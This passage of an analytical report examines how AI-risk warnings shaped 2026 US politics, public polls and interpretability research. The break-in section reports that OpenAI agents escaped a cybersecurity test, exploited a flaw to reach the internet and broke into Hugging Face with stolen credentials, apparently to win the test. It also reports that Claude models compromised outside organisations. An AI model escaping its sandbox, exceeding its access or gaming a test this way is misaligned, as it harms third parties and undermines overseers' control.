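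| 4 October | | | Trump announced the leader of a federal task force |
| 9 November | | | News agencies reported that Trump didn't "mind guardrails" |
| 19 November | | | Trump opposed strict regulation at a summit in China |

### Mythos and the June order

Anthropic found that Mythos was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, so it withheld the model from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations to help them secure their software. The White House then prepared an order under which developers could voluntarily share powerful models with the government up to 90 days before release. Although the order had no penalties and required no licences, the White House cancelled the signing on 21 May after objections from Silicon Valley. Lee (2026) describes the cancellation in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* and concludes that Trump's attitude to AI remained relaxed even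 after Mythos.

Trump signed an order four days after Lee's article appeared. The order was still voluntary, and the early-access period had fallen from 90 days to 30. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) treats the shorter period as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation, and credits Mythos and a similar OpenAI system with reshaping the government's approach.

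The break-in at Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay all came later, so none of them can have caused this order. Trump's government had started to supervise frontier models before the year's most famous warnings. Nolan reports that in the two months after the order, it used export controls to suspend two Anthropic models and made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. Both measures were much stronger than anything in the order.

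Mythos is harder to classify. It had a new capability, but officials learned of it because Anthropic announced that the model was too dangerous to release. A company that didn't fear catastrophe might have sold the model, and the government would have learned of the danger only after the first people were harmed. If so, Anthropic's caution brought the government's response forward, though perhaps only by weeks, since OpenAI announced its own hacking model soon afterwards.

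The order's content looks more like a response to a capability than to a decade of warnings. It directed agencies to design classified tests of how well models can attack computer systems, and a model's category depends on that ability. The tests do not cover loss of control, which the British institute had tested for since 2023. Advocates had promoted early government access to models, but intelligence agencies have their own reasons to want early access to a powerful hacking tool.

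### The break-in and the warnings after it

In July, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test, used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials. They were apparently trying to gain an advantage in the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and told the police before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible, as Nolan reports.

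According to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), Anthropic disclosed days after OpenAI's incident that three versions of Claude had compromised the systems of three organisations. Someone had misconfigured a test and given the models internet access. Meta admitted to a similar accident.

These incidents are a strong rival explanation for the politics that followed, because people who might never have read the advocates' predictions could see them come true. A legislator who had ignored every open letter could still object to an AI company's software breaking into another company.

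The staff statement of 28 July shows how an incident and earlier advocacy can work together. It came out just after OpenAI's disclosure, which probably helps explain why so many people signed. But its main request was for tools to "deliberately pace" AI development, and Anthropic had already argued in research published in June that the world lacked such tools. The break-in therefore can't be the source of the idea, and at most made people more willing to support it.

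Sanders announced his bill on 3 September, five days before Coxon's resignation and nine days before Amodei's essay, so he was not responding to either. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that his office said the bill was necessary because of the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. His announcement quoted messages the escaped agents had sent one another. NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026) reports that the announcement also cited the July staff statement and an earlier remark by Amodei that AI systems were hard to control.

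The incidents explain the date of the bill better than its contents. A legislator reacting only to a break-in might have proposed tougher security rules or made companies liable for what their agents do. Sanders instead proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The ban resembles the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, and the pause resembles its 2023 letter. Sanders had also called for a pause before. The dates rule out Coxon and Amodei's essay as causes, but older warnings could have influenced the bill.

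Sanders and his co-sponsor, Representative Greg Casar, presented the full text of their bill 20 days after the announcement. Most of the main provisions were in the first summary, including prison sentences of up to 20 years and the forced closure of companies that broke the law. A halt to AI that develops new AI in place of humans may have been added later. It appears in the sponsors' press release of 23 September, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, but not in MeriTalk's account of the earlier announcement. Between the announcement and the release, Amodei had made this his main concern. He may have influenced the sponsors, or MeriTalk may have left the point out.

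The September warnings could also have helped the bill win support. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and possible presidential candidates were hurrying to publish their own AI plans. The same article gave the bill little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

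Coxon had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. He resigned on the night of 8 September (some outlets date it to the 9th because of the time difference) and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish report of his resignation, quotes him as saying that warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for American laboratories to agree to slow down. Crediting the incidents was slightly against his interest, since he hoped his own warning would matter.

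Amodei also gave the break-in as a reason for his essay, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. The incident therefore had some of its political effect through the warnings it inspired. Estimating what the September warnings added requires comparing what happened with a world in which the break-in took place but the people who had seen it from inside the industry kept quiet. A comparison with a world without the break-in would also credit the warnings with the effects the incident had on its own.

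### Trump's replies

The quickest political response to Amodei's essay was an attack by Trump. On 13 September he told reporters that "negative forces" were exaggerating the danger, and the next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* presents his posts as a reply to Amodei, Altman and Musk. The timing and content support this reading, so his reaction is one of the few in 2026 that can be traced to particular warnings with some confidence.

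Other Republicans were calmer but no more helpful to the advocates. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, told the companies to slow down on their own if they were frightened, and to stop pretending they needed permission. He suspected they were worried about being sued for damaging cyberattacks, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). None of the three men had favoured strict regulation before the essay, so their remarks don't show that the essay turned them against regulation.

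Two weeks later the heads of the leading companies signed an accord at the White House. It provides for internal controls, risk reviews, outside audits and board oversight, but nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei's essay may have influenced the provision for audits, since he had asked for outside evaluators inside every frontier company. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) mentions other pressures on the politicians. Just before the midterm elections, voters feared for their jobs, and communities near data centres worried about electricity bills and water. OpenAI had also announced, the day before the signing, that it was holding back a model that had failed its safety tests.

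The task force has a similar mixture of causes. Trump said in September that he would create it, and on 4 October he confirmed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its head. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) says concern in Washington had "gained force" from the incidents that began at Hugging Face. Clayton emphasised the danger of falling behind China.

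Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force's charter includes the question of whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. The break-in is the obvious reason to consider this, since Hugging Face had to find the intruders for itself. But California had already required reports of serious AI incidents since January, under a law that descended from the advocates' bill. If Congress eventually adopts such a requirement, it may do so because of the break-in, with the state laws as its model.

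Trump's tone softened in November. When CBS asked him about the risks of AI, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the country far behind China. This may have been a response to the recent election rather than a delayed success for the advocates. Vesti.bg's *Тръмп е готов да работи с демократите по предпазни мерки*, a Bulgarian report based on Reuters, says that Democrats had won control of both houses of Congress from January. Trump made the remark while discussing whether he would work with Democrats, and needing their votes gave him a reason to sound flexible whatever he thought of AI.

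Ten days after the reports of that interview, he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and then rejected regulation that would stifle it. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "globalist regulation", while IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, which relied on the White House press pool, has "robust regulation". The difference matters because he could reject international control and still accept rules at home, whereas opposing robust regulation would take back much of what he told CBS.

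## Surveys and experiments on what warnings do to public opinion

Trump said in November that he didn't mind guardrails, just after voters had given the Democrats control of Congress. Warnings can influence policy through this kind of electoral pressure. If they frighten enough voters, politicians have a reason to act even if they aren't convinced of the danger themselves. Critics fear that talk of extinction instead draws attention away from present harms.

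Nobody can choose at random which countries hear warnings about AI, but researchers can choose at random which people do.

### Three experiments with news headlines

The best evidence comes from three online experiments by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

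Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, and the control group read nothing. One group read about AI as a threat to human survival, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would react to the content and not to the writing.

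Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the May and June experiments also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. The table gives the effects of the extinction headlines.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
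| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few are likely to fall below that threshold by chance.

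The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, raising their ratings by 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5. That is 7 per cent of the scale's range, a fair amount for a few minutes' reading. Six of the seven results for present harms also rose, though only one rose clearly. Participants who had read about extinction still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

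The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms, which the critics would predict. The fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not reappear in the larger June experiment. However, that experiment included no Britons, so a small distraction effect in Britain remains possible.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about a petition and about AI policies, but their article gives effect sizes only for capability, likelihood and impact. The article is good evidence that warnings raise concern, but it provides no evidence on whether they raise support for regulation.

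A longer warning may have a bigger effect, at least on newcomers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development went ahead unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent during the event. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20 per cent lowered them. The audience had chosen to come and the survey had no comparison group, so the size of the change is weak evidence about the general public. But if newcomers are the easiest to persuade, warnings should have less effect as the public hears more of them.

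### What a single reading can't show

By 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of headlines about extinction. If that coverage had changed people's minds, it had done so in every group, so comparing the groups could not reveal it. The experiments measure the effect of five more headlines, which may be much smaller than the effect of the first few hundred. Participants also answered straight after reading, and their opinions may have reverted by the next day.

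A bigger problem is that participants in the experiments could rate every danger highly, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and Senate committees have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the Zurich experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not in the institutions that set agendas, hand out funding and write rules. None of the experiments was about legislators, who also hear from lobbyists and their own staff.

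### The distraction argument, premise by premise

The critics include the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell and the editors of *Nature*. Nick Clegg made a similar complaint as Meta's president of global affairs, so the argument can suit a technology company as well as its opponents.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument as follows:

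1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies direct public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether the premises are true. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each supposed effect is real, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

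Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this. They attribute executives' large say in AI policy to the companies' existing power. Executives also had a large say in tobacco and energy policy, where they usually played the risks down. Swoboda and colleagues find little sign that companies steer debate towards the future, and mention that Google's chief executive publicly called his chatbot's biased images "unacceptable". As for politicians, Newsom signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing SB 1047, and Biden's order dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs.

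They also reject the second premise, because attention to one danger of AI may increase attention to others. But they concede that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about bias might want companies to clean up their training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider that a waste of effort.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms is largely unsupported. One of them, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which is among the groups the argument criticizes. Their examples also show only that politicians did something about present harms, while critics claim that they would have done more without the warnings. The critics' claim doesn't require all four effects, since it would hold if legislators had limited time and spent some of it on extinction.

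The best evidence against that comes from California, where legislators passed many bills on present harms in the same year as SB 1047. Britain is a harder case. Swoboda and colleagues compare the Bletchley summit to climate summits, which naturally spend little time on habitat loss. The comparison explains why a summit about extinction would neglect bias, but not why Britain chose extinction as the main subject. However, the money for Britain's taskforce was originally meant for infrastructure and public services, so redirecting it took little directly from work on present harms.

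Swoboda and colleagues also rely on a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum who tried to measure distraction in 2023. The contributor worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics. They looked at new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followers of AI ethics advocates, grants to those advocates' organisations, and a parallel with environmentalism. Searches for most present harms and their critics had held steady or grown since the spring of 2023. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021.

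The contributor also estimated how other searches changed when interest in extinction rose. Most did not measurably change. For each standard deviation of extra interest in extinction, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by the same amount. These estimates control for general interest in AI, but assume that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which the contributor admitted was unrealistic. The data also stop in late 2023, and foundations can take a year or more to change their priorities. The analysis was a useful early check that ruled out a sudden collapse in attention to present harms, but not a gradual loss.

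### Do nearer harms move people more?

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe think their own side is using the wrong message. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

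Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI improves itself faster and faster seems unrealistic. And they respond best to dangers they can connect with their own lives. Most of the research behind these claims is not about AI, so the researchers tested some messages themselves.

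An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages on six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction ranked last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages against each other, so one comes last even if they all work. Participants also didn't have to sign a petition or call a legislator. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and AI-designed weapons are one of the catastrophes advocates warn about. The test is therefore stronger evidence against using the word "extinction" than against warning of catastrophe in general.

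Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, even after the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, who had confided in a chatbot. People can worry without searching, but such low search interest is a poor result for letters that made headlines around the world.

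The effect of warnings on public opinion matters less if the warnings were reaching officials directly. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute without a mass movement demanding one. The recommended strategy of mobilising voters over chatbots and children also risks producing a law limited to that issue. Trippenbach and colleagues expect such campaigns to create demand for broader rules, but they did not test this.

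### Polls before and after the 2023 warnings

A poll taken after a warning is hard to interpret unless the same pollster asked the same question beforehand. Our World in Data notes that such repeated polls are rare for AI. One of the few comes from Britain, where YouGov has asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. In 2016, 5 per cent chose robots or AI, and in February 2022, 7 per cent did. According to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023), the figure reached 17 per cent just after the extinction statement, and no other cause had risen. Support for government contingency plans against AI rose 20 points to 64 per cent.

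ChatGPT came out between the last two polls, so the increase can't all be attributed to the warnings. But a popular chatbot isn't an obvious reason to expect extinction, and some of the increase probably came from people who had just heard experts predict it. Nuclear war still ranked far higher, at 55 per cent.

In the United States, YouGov (2023) asked people how concerned they were that AI might end the human race. Later polls repeated the question.

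| Date | Very or somewhat concerned | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | The pause letter had come out 12 days earlier |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | The extinction statement and the Bletchley summit |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | A year without a warning of similar prominence |
| March 2025 | 37% | |
| June 2025 | 43% | |

The series starts too late to measure the effect of the pause letter. It does show that the extinction statement had no lasting effect on this measure, because YouGov (2023) found slightly less concern in November than in April. The figure then dropped further, to the 36 per cent reported by MarketingProfs, so any concern the letter had raised faded for many people.

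No famous open letter came out shortly before fear of extinction rose in the spring of 2025. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans expecting AI to have a negative effect on society also rose, from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025. The rise in fear of extinction seems to have been part of a general turn against AI.

By 2026 the change had become partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals had risen from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while among conservatives it had barely moved, from 45 to 44 per cent. Both groups could read the same warnings, so the difference may have more to do with Trump's enthusiasm for the industry, or with which politicians and broadcasters each group trusts.

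### Polls before and after September 2026

The effect of the September 2026 warnings was easier to test, because pollsters had asked about AI only months before. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a March Quinnipiac University poll in which 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, put the figure at 53 per cent. Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and the Hugging Face break-in all happened between the two polls.

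This question is an imprecise measure, because someone newly afraid of extinction might still expect AI to be useful at work. The same September poll found that 73 per cent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but Quinnipiac had no earlier figure to compare with it.

Reuters and Ipsos asked a broader question at shorter intervals. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society in a poll that ended on 20 September, compared with 36 per cent in August. The break-in was already public in August, so this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the September warnings. But the September poll had 1,277 respondents, so a three-point change could easily be due to chance. In the same poll, 69 per cent said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling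 for a slowdown, so the warnings had reached most respondents.

Other September polls found plenty of worry but can't show what caused it. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that 48 per cent favoured a pause in developing more advanced models and 31 per cent opposed one. In April 2023, soon after the pause letter, a YouGov poll had found 69 per cent in favour of a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The wording differed too much to conclude that support had fallen, but these results give no sign that three years of warnings had gradually persuaded the public.

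Americans have also become more worried about things the famous letters hardly mentioned. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54 to 64 per cent in the year to March. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) reports that 71 per cent now expect AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64 per cent in 2024. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. Advocates can claim a little credit for the fear about jobs, because Amodei has warned about job losses too. But most of this worry looks like a reaction to the technology and the companies selling it, and would probably have arisen even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

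### Did donors turn Americans against AI?

The adviser David Sacks thinks warnings about AI have made Americans distrust it. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes his claim that donors close to effective altruism manufactured this distrust with more than $1 billion. As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 per cent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

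Americans worry more about other harms from technology than about the extinction risk the donors warn about, which suggests that the donors did not cause the gap. In a YouGov survey about technology in general, 84 per cent were concerned about misinformation and 83 per cent about privacy, but 41 per cent about technology ending the human race. American fear of extinction also fell between 2023 and the end of 2024, although the donors kept giving. The $1 billion was for studying and reducing the risk as well as talking about it, so much of it paid for research that few voters have heard of.

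Results from other countries also weaken Sacks's argument. His two percentages match those in Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, which took them from an Ipsos survey. In that survey, Indonesia and Thailand were nearly as optimistic as China, at 80 and 77 per cent, while Canada and the Netherlands were close to the United States, at 40 and 36 per cent. The donors probably didn't run an equally successful campaign in the Netherlands. English-language warnings do reach people in other countries, so Sacks could still be right, but the pattern looks more like a difference between rich countries and fast-growing ones.

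China and the United States also differ in many other ways that could affect the answers:

- **Censorship:** The Chinese government controls the press, and people may hesitate to criticise a technology it promotes.
- **Who answers:** Online surveys in China mostly reach people in cities who are richer and better educated than average.
- **Economic history:** Most Chinese adults have seen living standards rise quickly alongside new technology.
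- **Regulation:** Chinese chatbots need official approval, which may reassure the people who use them.
- **Trust in companies:** In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.
- **Local disputes:** Birnbaum reports that 65 per cent of Americans oppose AI data centres in their own community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise.

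Nobody has worked out how much each of these contributes, and Sacks's comparison of two countries can't separate their effects from one another or from the effect of donor money. The donors may have had more influence on officials, for instance through the Horizon fellows, than on the public.

### From opinion to law

Even a large change in opinion affects regulation only if politicians respond to it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, but Congress had not passed such a requirement.

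Trippenbach and colleagues explain this by salience, meaning how important people think an issue is compared with others. In their five-country survey, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. Politicians risk little by ignoring 86 per cent of voters on a subject that few of them vote on. Officials and organised interests usually decide what happens on such subjects, so the warnings' influence on advisers and company heads may have mattered more than their effect on public opinion.

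Sunak came closest to describing a link between public opinion and policy. In the week after the extinction statement, he said people would be concerned by the reports and that he wanted them to be "reassured" that the government was looking at the problem. He was evidently thinking about voters, but he had taken up the subject before the statement appeared. Public worry may have given him a reason to advertise a policy he already favoured.

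In 2008 the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled New Mexico voters about a spending proposal, then sent the local results to a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators. Those who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. A similar experiment before a vote on a frontier AI bill would show whether voters' worries about AI affect the law.

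## Interpretability research: its origins, its funding and its growth

No one can observe how Europe or California would have regulated AI without the warnings about its risks, but interpretability research offers something closer to a natural comparison, because two groups of researchers took it up separately. One group came from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and mostly wanted to know how language models handle grammar and meaning. Many people in the other group feared that AI would cause a catastrophe. The more of the second group's work the NLP researchers were already doing, the less difference the warnings can have made to the field.

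### Looking inside networks before the warnings

Scientists studied the inside of neural networks long before 2014. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this work back to at least the 1980s, when Hinton showed that the units of a network could learn recognisable concepts. In 1991 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman analysed how a network's internal activity changed as it processed a sentence one word at a time. After deep learning succeeded at recognising images in 2012, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised what each layer of an image-recognition network responded to, and found edges in the early layers and more complicated patterns in the later ones.

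NLP researchers began to publish similar studies of language models in about 2016. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field by two participants, describes their methods. A common one was probing, in which a researcher feeds sentences into a model, records the activity in one layer and trains a small classifier to predict something from it, such as which words are nouns. If the classifier succeeds, the layer contains that information, although the model may not use it. Critics soon found that some probes seemed to extract more from random numbers than from a trained model, which suggested that the probes were learning the answers themselves. Researchers later tried to correct for this when designing probes.

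The first BlackboxNLP workshop, held in 2018, was one of the most popular workshops at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020 the association gave interpretability its own track at its main conference. Interpretability therefore had an established place in academia more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

NLP researchers give mostly ordinary reasons for valuing interpretability research. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues surveyed 138 people in the field for *From Insights to Actions* (2024), and all but five thought interpretability and analysis research was important. Ninety per cent valued it for showing what models can and can't do, 66 per cent for explaining models to users, and half for making models more capable.

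### The people who came because of AI risk

The second group formed around Chris Olah. In 2015, while working at Google, he attended an effective altruism conference where AI risk was the main topic of conversation. The next year he, Amodei and others wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential list of research topics. So Olah had met the advocates and joined in some of their work well before he coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020.

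That doesn't mean they gave him the idea. He was already comparing neural networks to computer programs in 2015, and interpretability was not among the five problems on the 2016 list. He may have been drawn to the work by curiosity and found another reason to do it in AI risk.

Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI published their Circuits articles between March 2020 and April 2021. They studied image models, trying to work out what individual neurons detected and how the connections between them combined simple features into complex ones. The usual method was to highlight the pixels that had most influenced a decision. Researchers increasingly doubted those highlights, and Olah wanted a name that would set his approach apart. Saphra and Wiegreffe consider his approach new and important for image models.

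Some of the team then moved to Anthropic and turned to language models, which NLP researchers had been studying for five years. One of the Anthropic group's best-known discoveries was the induction head. An attention head is a component that lets a model use information from earlier words. When a model is given the letters ABABA, one head helps to find an earlier A, another picks out the letter that came after it, and the model predicts B. NLP researchers had already described individual heads that behaved predictably, and the new work explained how two heads worked together.

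The articles attracted people from outside NLP, and sometimes from outside machine learning. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, they had often been drawn to the subject by arguments that language models threatened human existence. Since 2021 many have entered through MATS, a training programme supported by an organisation concerned with existential risk. They shared results on internet forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops, but seldom in academic journals or at conferences until mid-2023. A few argued against publishing at all, in case their findings helped companies build more powerful AI.

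The evidence linking the warnings to interpretability research is unusually direct. A good number of the researchers changed careers because of the argument that AI might be catastrophic, and many of them said so. With the British taskforce, one has to guess what ministers were thinking.

### Rediscoveries and additions

When these newcomers started publishing at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that their papers ignored earlier work. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, criticised one paper for overlooking about five years of research on its subject, including better methods that it could have compared its results with. Others joked that there was a season for reinventing probing.

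The complaints were fair for some methods and less so for others.

| Method | What it does | Earlier work | What the newcomers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Tests what information a layer contains | NLP researchers used it by 2016 | Reused it |
| Activation patching | Copies activity from one run of a model into another to see which part changes the answer | NLP researchers published it in 2020 | Made it a standard tool, but a popular guide credited a 2022 paper |
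| Sparse coding | Separates tangled activity into simpler patterns | Neuroscientists used it in the 1990s and NLP researchers by 2018 | Applied it to large language models and extracted millions of patterns |
| Circuit analysis | Traces how several components produce a behaviour together | NLP researchers mostly studied components one by one | Made it the centre of their research |

Sparse autoencoders are the best example of a method to which AI companies mainly added scale. Researchers need them because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a list of active neurons hard to interpret. The mathematics was already decades old in 2023, when Anthropic's researchers published promising results on a small language model. Teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon released their own versions. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 the method worked on models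 with billions of parameters. A university group could have had the same idea but would have struggled to pay for the computing.

Saphra and Wiegreffe criticise the newcomers for several pages, then conclude that they are "responsible for" the whole field's "newfound popularity". This is stronger evidence than most claims of credit, because both researchers belonged to the group whose work the newcomers had overlooked. Still, the conclusion was not entirely against their interests, since they wanted the two groups to cooperate, and by 2024 NLP researchers stood to gain from good relations with the richer group.

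Some of the new popularity also came from relabeling. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe NLP researchers who started to call their work "mechanistic" because students wanted to study mechanistic interpretability and funders wanted to pay for it. Counting papers that use the word would therefore credit the newcomers with research that NLP researchers would have done anyway.

### Who paid for it

Donors worried about AI risk began to fund academic interpretability research before ChatGPT's release. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker behind the Horizon fellowships, first supported David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University in April 2022. It added $562,128 over two years that November and later recommended another $1,095,017 over two years (Open Philanthropy, 2024). It also gave Harvard $1 million for research led by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, part of which asks whether language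 models form an internal representation of the user. Open Philanthropy classed all these grants as work on the potential risks of advanced AI.

Bau, Wattenberg and Viégas had all studied the internal workings of neural networks before they received this money, so the grants did not create their interest. The grants probably paid for more students and larger experiments, and may have shifted the research towards questions that worried the donor.

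Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023) announced a grant of $116,072 for Sam Marks to do postdoctoral research in Bau's laboratory. Marks later led the experiment at Anthropic in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. He might have found another job in the field without the grant, but the link between the grant and the result is clearer here than in most accounts of philanthropy's influence.

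At least for this laboratory, government funding was larger than philanthropic funding. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation awarded Northeastern $9 million for a project led by Bau that lets academics examine large models on shared computers, about five times the total of the three Open Philanthropy grants to Northeastern with published amounts. The philanthropic support came two years earlier, though, and may have helped Bau's group win the public money. If so, the donors' contribution was to start the work sooner and make it look like a safe investment.

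AI companies probably spend more on interpretability research than the donors do, but they rarely publish the budgets of individual research teams, so outsiders have to judge their investment by what they release. In the rough citation count from the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic and Google DeepMind led OpenAI, and the other companies were far behind. The leaders of all three companies signed the extinction statement. No leader of Meta signed it, and Meta has produced much less interpretability research despite having more money than Anthropic.

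The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Olah's choice of employer accounts for a good deal of Anthropic's lead. If he and his colleagues had stayed at OpenAI, the ranking might look different without any change in the total amount of research. Second, a company can make interpretability research easier without fearing a catastrophe. Meta also helps the field by publishing the weights of its Llama models, which researchers without access to a company's private models often use.

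### Soldiers, privacy law and customers

Other people wanted AI systems to explain their decisions for reasons unrelated to extinction. In 2017 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a four-year programme on explainable AI to help soldiers and analysts judge when to trust a machine. Since May 2018 the EU's data protection law has required organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Banks, hospitals and insurers also have to justify decisions to customers and regulators.

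*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes explainable AI as a direct response to demands from companies and researchers. The paper's searches of a large academic database fit that account, finding two works on explainable AI in 2017 and 22 in 2018, the year the European law took effect. The number of works mentioning "interpretable machine learning" rose from 4 in 2014 to 960 in 2024, but only 23 works that year combined "mechanistic interpretability" with machine learning.

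The gap between 960 and 23 makes the mechanistic branch look smaller than it was. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka point out that much of its research appeared on blogs, which the database doesn't cover, and that many relevant papers don't use the term. Even so, the numbers show that a large field devoted to explaining AI would exist even if nobody had warned that AI could cause extinction.

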